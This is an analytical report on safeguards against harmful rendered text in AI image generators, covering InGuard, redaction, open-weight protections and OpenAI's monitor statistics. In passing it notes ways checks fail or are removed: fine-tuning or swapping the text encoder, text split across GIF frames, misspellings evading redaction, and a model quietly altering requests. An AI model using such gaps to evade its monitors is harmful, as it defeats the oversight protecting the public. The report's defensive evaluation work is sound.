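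*InGuard* adds three components to a generator without changing its weights. A classifier grades each request as unsafe, risky or benign from the generator's own encoding of the prompt, so it doesn't need a separate language model. The system refuses unsafe requests and lets benign ones through. For risky requests, a second component shifts parts of the encoding towards safer content. A detector then estimates the finished picture partway through generation and stops the process if the estimate looks unsafe.

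Across five open-weight generators, InGuard produced safe results for 97.9% to 98.8% of the prompts in its benchmark, and it changed harmless pictures much less than a conventional pair of filters did. When the detector stopped a request, it saved at least half of the denoising steps. If it stops 1% of all requests, total computation for generation falls by only about 0.5%, because the other requests still run in full.

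The benchmark covers pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters. These are easier to recognise halfway through generation than a sentence is, because Doraemon is still recognisable at a level of blur that makes a phone number unreadable. Running OCR on the halfway estimates of images of harmless signs would show how early the words become readable. Until someone tries this, the results are not evidence that a mid-generation check works for rendered text.

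### Blocking, regenerating and redacting

When an image filter finds harmful text in a finished picture, the operator can block the picture, generate another, or hide the text. Blocking is the simplest option, but the worst for users whose pictures were harmless. It is safest when the picture serves no purpose without its text. For example, a forged receipt is useless with every line covered, so there is little reason to deliver it.

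Regenerating works well when the problem came from chance, such as an unrequested line on a mock newspaper, but not when the request itself causes the harm. Suppose a request produces harmful text every time and the filter catches 90% of such pictures, with independent errors. With one attempt, the user has a 10% chance of receiving a harmful picture. If the system retries after each block, up to three attempts in total, the chance rises to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The operator should therefore allow at most one retry, and change the request before retrying, for instance by supplying approved wording. A retry also roughly doubles the wait.

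Redaction means blurring or overwriting the text in an otherwise acceptable picture. It suits images such as a street scene with one insult on a distant wall. It can also remove joint harm, for example by covering a "Safe to eat" label on a picture of a death cap. Kumar and colleagues point out that redaction depends on the system recognising the offensive text, so a misspelled insult may stay uncovered.

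Overwriting the text with a solid colour is safer than blurring it, because a mild blur leaves words readable. The operator also has to decide how much to cover. Suppose a generated leaflet reads "Take two tablets. Never take more than eight a day", and the check wrongly flags the second sentence because it mentions a large dose. Covering only that sentence would remove the warning and leave the instruction. Covering the whole block of text avoids this but hides more of the picture. The system should then check the redacted picture again and tell the user what it has hidden. None of these papers compares blocking, regenerating and redacting on the same pictures, so an operator would have to measure which gives users the most usable results.

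### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that hosts its generator controls every step between the request and the picture, so users cannot skip its filters. The best combination for a hosted model is a prompt filter for clear violations, a language model that drafts any missing text, and a check of the finished picture that examines the words and scene together. If the prompt filter catches 60% of harmful requests and the image filter catches 90% of the rest, together they catch 96%. The 90% has to be measured on requests that passed the prompt filter, because those are likely to be harder than average. Changing the generator's weights adds little for a hosted model, and on present evidence it would spoil too many harmless signs.

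Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the accompanying filters, including InGuard's components, which are separate from the generator. Protection built into the weights is harder to remove, which is the main argument for NSFW-Intervention despite its damage to harmless text.

Even so, this protection is fragile. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) found that safety methods in image generators frequently break down when people fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes, such as teaching it a drawing style. A user could therefore remove the protection by accident, and someone trying to remove it would find it even easier. If the protection is in the text encoder, a user could also replace the encoder with the freely available original CLIP. Developers cannot recall unmodified copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

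NSFW-Intervention is also narrow in scope. It learns to replace offensive words, but forged receipts and false notices use ordinary words. Preventing a model from writing "Budget meeting cancelled" would also block people who need to announce a real cancellation.

Developers of open-weight models can still release a protected version by default, with filters switched on, and test whether the protection survives routine fine-tuning. This would mainly help people who want to avoid offensive text. In April 2026, Koltermann reported that the researchers had not yet released their modified models, and quoted Kumar recommending the approach for educational and publicly accessible systems. A school that runs an open-weight model on its own server controls the whole system, so it can also use the same filters as a hosted service. When someone runs an unprotected copy at home, the picture can't realistically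 be checked until they upload it to a website that screens images.

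## What deployed systems report, and what errors cost at their scale

OpenAI hosts its image generator, so it can check both the request and the finished picture. In 2026 it published test results for three versions of these checks. The results show how much each layer catches but do not include a separate figure for rendered text.

The system has the two layers described earlier. The prompt layer screens the request, and in the image layer a safety reasoning model, the monitor, checks the generator's inputs and outputs. For Images 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing uploaded pictures together with the instructions for editing them, because a harmless picture and a harmless instruction can produce a harmful edit. For example, a user might upload a genuine café receipt and ask to change the total from 6.00 to 60.00.

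### How much each layer catches

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating pictures each layer would have stopped. In thinking mode, the generator produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

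| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke a rule | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks have much lower recall in thinking mode, but about the same share of pictures gets through. OpenAI trained thinking mode to respond to harmful requests with safe pictures, which probably works best on the most blatant requests and would leave the checks with harder cases. The prompt layer's recall may also be lower because thinking mode researches and plans the picture itself, so the request contains less of what appears in it. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

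The two layers overlap heavily. In standard mode, both caught 469 of the 685 violating pictures, the image layer alone caught 129, and the prompt layer alone caught 60. For an operator who already filters prompts, the image layer's value depends on how many of the 156 pictures missed by the prompt layer it catches. It caught 129 of them, or 82.7%, somewhat less than its overall rate of 87.3%. In thinking mode, it caught 76.0% of the pictures the prompt layer missed, almost equal to its overall rate in that mode.

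All these percentages depend on the grader. If the grader and the monitor both miss a line of small print on a leaflet, the picture counts as a safe output. OpenAI does not report how often the grader agrees with people, and it gives no false positive rate. The grader rated 2,427 of the standard-mode pictures acceptable, but OpenAI does not say how many of those its checks would have blocked.

### From Images 2.0 to 2.6

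For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported what a user would have received after each adversarial prompt. It tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0.

| Model | Safe picture | Unsafe picture, blocked | Unsafe picture, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Both new models produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 did. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so the evidence that the new models generate fewer unsafe pictures is stronger than the evidence that fewer reach users. Dividing the blocked pictures by all the unsafe ones gives a rough recall of 93% for Images 2.0 and Flare and 95% for Sunburst.

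Images 2.0 let through 1.64% in this test but 0.9% in its own system card. A change in the prompts, the grader or the safeguards could produce a gap of that size, so the product had not necessarily become worse. Rates from different cards therefore provide little evidence of progress unless OpenAI ran both versions in the same test.

OpenAI also split the Images 2.5 results into nine policy areas. Sunburst and Flare had their highest rates of showing unsafe pictures in "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", at 2.86% and 3.27%, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. Judging by its name, this area could include fraud and dangerous instructions, where most of the harm often comes from the words. The three rates would fit 7, 8 and 6 unsafe pictures out of 245, which is far too few to rank the models. For extremism, neither new model let through any unsafe pictures, but the reported percentages would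 fit a group of just 39 prompts. A system that fails on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of handling all 39 without an error.

Images 2.6 followed in November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it, and Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reported the main results. On 3,077 adversarial prompts, the safeguards failed to block violating output 1.72% of the time for Sunburst (about 53 cases) and 2.14% for Flare (about 66). OpenAI compared the versions directly and found no significant overall difference from Images 2.5, although both rates look worse than that version's.

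The new version can also make animated GIFs, which it does by drawing a sheet of sequential frames and looping them, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Arab48 reported that OpenAI acknowledged checking each frame separately can miss a violation that comes from the movement or the sequence. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still pictures, and said that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Text split across frames can cause the same problem. A GIF that shows "Budget meeting" in one frame and "cancelled" in the next makes a false claim that neither frame contains, as the pair of slides did. Since the generator draws the frames on one sheet, a monitor could read the whole sheet before the animation plays.

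### The biology safeguards

OpenAI's tests of dangerous biological instructions come closest to a test of rendered text, because a picture that teaches a procedure usually needs labels and sentences. After its bioweapons expert found some infographics from Images 2.0 accurate enough to help a novice, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images. The monitor applies that policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings in its wider search for misuse and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

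OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images and reported recall and precision "comparable" to those of its similar text checks, but published neither number. If all 772 images were harmful and the monitor caught 95% of them, the margin of error on recall would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the test would be large enough to give a useful figure. Precision is harder to interpret even when a developer publishes it, because it depends on the share of harmless pictures in the test. A monitor with high precision on a test set full of dangerous diagrams could still raise mostly false alarms on ordinary biology worksheets.

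The expert checked the pictures but not the monitor. Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card includes an outside group's confirmation of the monitor's performance.

Between those two versions, OpenAI widened its view of the dangers an image model can pose. In April it argued that image models could not create and run code to scale up cyberattacks, and reported no evidence of meaningful cyber risk. In September it tested cybersecurity as well as biology, using the drawn answers described earlier.

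This method makes an image model's results easier to compare with a chatbot's, but a wrong answer has more possible causes. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the right answer and misdraw a digit. A low score could therefore underestimate what a later version with better lettering would reveal. The test also grades only the final answer, while an infographic might help a novice by laying out a clear sequence of partly correct steps. Given these uncertainties, OpenAI's decision to keep the biological safeguards makes sense, even though the results were below its "High" threshold.

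### What the averages can hide

OpenAI's first system card for native image generation, published in March 2025, listed rendered text and instructional diagrams as a new source of risk. But neither the Images 2.0 nor the Images 2.5 card separates harmful words from harmful scenes, so a hateful slogan on a blank wall and a hateful caricature with no words would both fall under "Hate".

A high average can coexist with poor performance on text. If 4% of the violating pictures in the Images 2.0 test were harmful because of their words, the checks could catch only half of those and 98% of the rest, and still reach the reported 96.1% (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.98). The 4%, half and 98% are invented, and OpenAI's monitor may be just as good with words as with scenes.

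In independent tests, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 refused only 5.38% of requests for harmful documents, diagrams and interfaces, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 96.1% on the same kind of material. OpenAI's prompts may include few such requests, or its policy may allow much of what Zhu and colleagues counted as harmful. The service they tested may also have had different filters from ChatGPT. OpenAI could narrow down these explanations by labelling each violating picture in its existing tests as depictive, inscriptive or joint harm and reporting recall for each category.

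Google DeepMind also publishes model cards for its image models, and an outside group, XSafeAI, has tested Google's Nano Banana Pro. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the model gave safe results for 52% of the prompts in T2ISafety, a benchmark for image generators, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's 99.1% for Images 2.0 because the prompts and the definition of a safe result differ. The T2ISafety rates also do not isolate rendered text.

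The two models failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the request and draw something milder, while Seedream either blocked the request or let it through, sometimes with a highly toxic result. Altering a request can make a quotation inaccurate, as with the minister's remark on the protest sign, but the image would still pass a test that scores only safety.

### Four billion pictures a week

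Estimating how many harmful pictures reach users in ordinary use requires the share of all pictures that are harmful, which OpenAI has not published, as well as recall and the false positive rate. The 1.72% for Images 2.6 is the share of adversarial prompts that succeeded in a test. Multiplying it by OpenAI's weekly output would give about 69 million, but this is not a meaningful estimate because almost nobody writes prompts like those in the test.

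In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that the company was generating more than 3 billion images a week. By November, OpenAI reported 4 billion. The table combines these figures with three assumed values that no one has measured for this system.

| | 3 billion a week | 4 billion a week |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images (assumed: 1 in 10,000) | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Harmful images caught (assumed recall: 95%) | 285,000 | 380,000 |
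| Harmful images missed | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless images flagged (assumed false positive rate: 1%) | About 30 million | About 40 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.94% | 0.94% |

The last row is the precision, and the volume cancels out of it. With p for the share of images that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = p × r ÷ [ p × r + (1 − p) × f ]

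When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate f than on recall r. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The next table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate for 4 billion images, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| False positive rate | Harmless images flagged each week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
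| 1% | 40 million | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 40,000 | 90% |

Research tests are too small to show that a check achieves the false positive rates in the lower rows. If a check flags none of n harmless pictures, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For the VLMs in FVH-Bench, that upper estimate is 1.5%, which would mean 60 million wrongly flagged pictures a week. To be confident that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need to test about 30,000 harmless pictures and get no flags. For rendered text, those pictures should include menus, protest signs and training slides, because pictures without words are too easy.

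If OpenAI rejected harmless pictures at the rate of about 0.3% from *UltraText Bench*, it would reject about 12 million a week. But that rate depends on just two prompts, and most people ask for much less text, so the real number could be far lower.

Text in images can be read even at very high volume. Facebook's Rosetta, an OCR system described in 2018, extracted text from more than a billion public images and video frames a day, partly to find content that broke the company's rules. OpenAI's 4 billion images a week is a little over half a billion a day. Judging that many images with a large VLM takes much more computing power than OCR does, but false alarms may be the harder problem. Some companies also sell moderation services that read text in images, and customers comparing them should ask for false positive rates on generated images as well as recall.

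### Deciding which errors to accept

People cannot review 40 million flags a week, which would take about 8,400 full-time reviewers at an assumed 30 seconds per flag. An operator could instead send every flagged picture to a slower, more thorough model. If that model also had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, the wrongful flags would fall from 40 million to about 400,000. About 160 people could review the remaining flags.

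The second check also clears some harmful pictures by mistake, so the number missed would rise from 20,000 to 39,000. The assumption that the two models' errors are independent is also optimistic. Both models may well misread the same ornate lettering, in which case the second check would remove fewer of the false alarms.

At a 1% false positive rate, a single check blocks about 105 harmless pictures for every harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Blocking 105 birthday cards to prevent one joking insult would be absurd. Blocking 105 biology diagrams to stop one usable recipe for a toxin is much easier to defend, although teachers would lose diagrams they wanted. A single threshold for all rendered text would therefore be a mistake, because an operator can accept far more false alarms on dangerous instructions than on mild abuse.

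OpenAI relies partly on marks of origin for images that get past moderation. It attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and since Images 2.5 it has also embedded Google DeepMind's invisible SynthID watermark. A café that receives a generated receipt could use either to discover that the receipt is not a scan. That would help with forgeries, where detectors perform poorly, but only if the recipient thinks to check. The marks don't help with insults or working instructions, because these are just as harmful when everyone knows a machine drew them.

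### Measuring errors in real use

An operator can measure the precision of its checks by having reviewers examine a sample of real flags and count how many are right. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained that companies widely deploy child-safety classifiers without documenting how well they work or where they fail. They wrote that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they cannot evaluate them.

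In November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, covering its performance in offline tests and its precision in real use. Reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on production images, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If both figures apply to the same images, the existing tool's precision is about 37% (0.72 × 0.52). The classifier does not target rendered text, but OpenAI could report the same kind of figure for images it blocks because of their text.

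Misses are much harder to count, because nobody has flagged them. Under the assumptions above, the checks would miss 20,000 of 4 billion pictures, or 1 in 200,000, so reviewers would need to look at about 200,000 random pictures to find one. OCR could narrow the search to pictures with a lot of lettering, and a different guard model could pick out the most suspicious transcripts. Reviewers would then find more misses for the same effort, though they would still overlook any text that OCR could not read.
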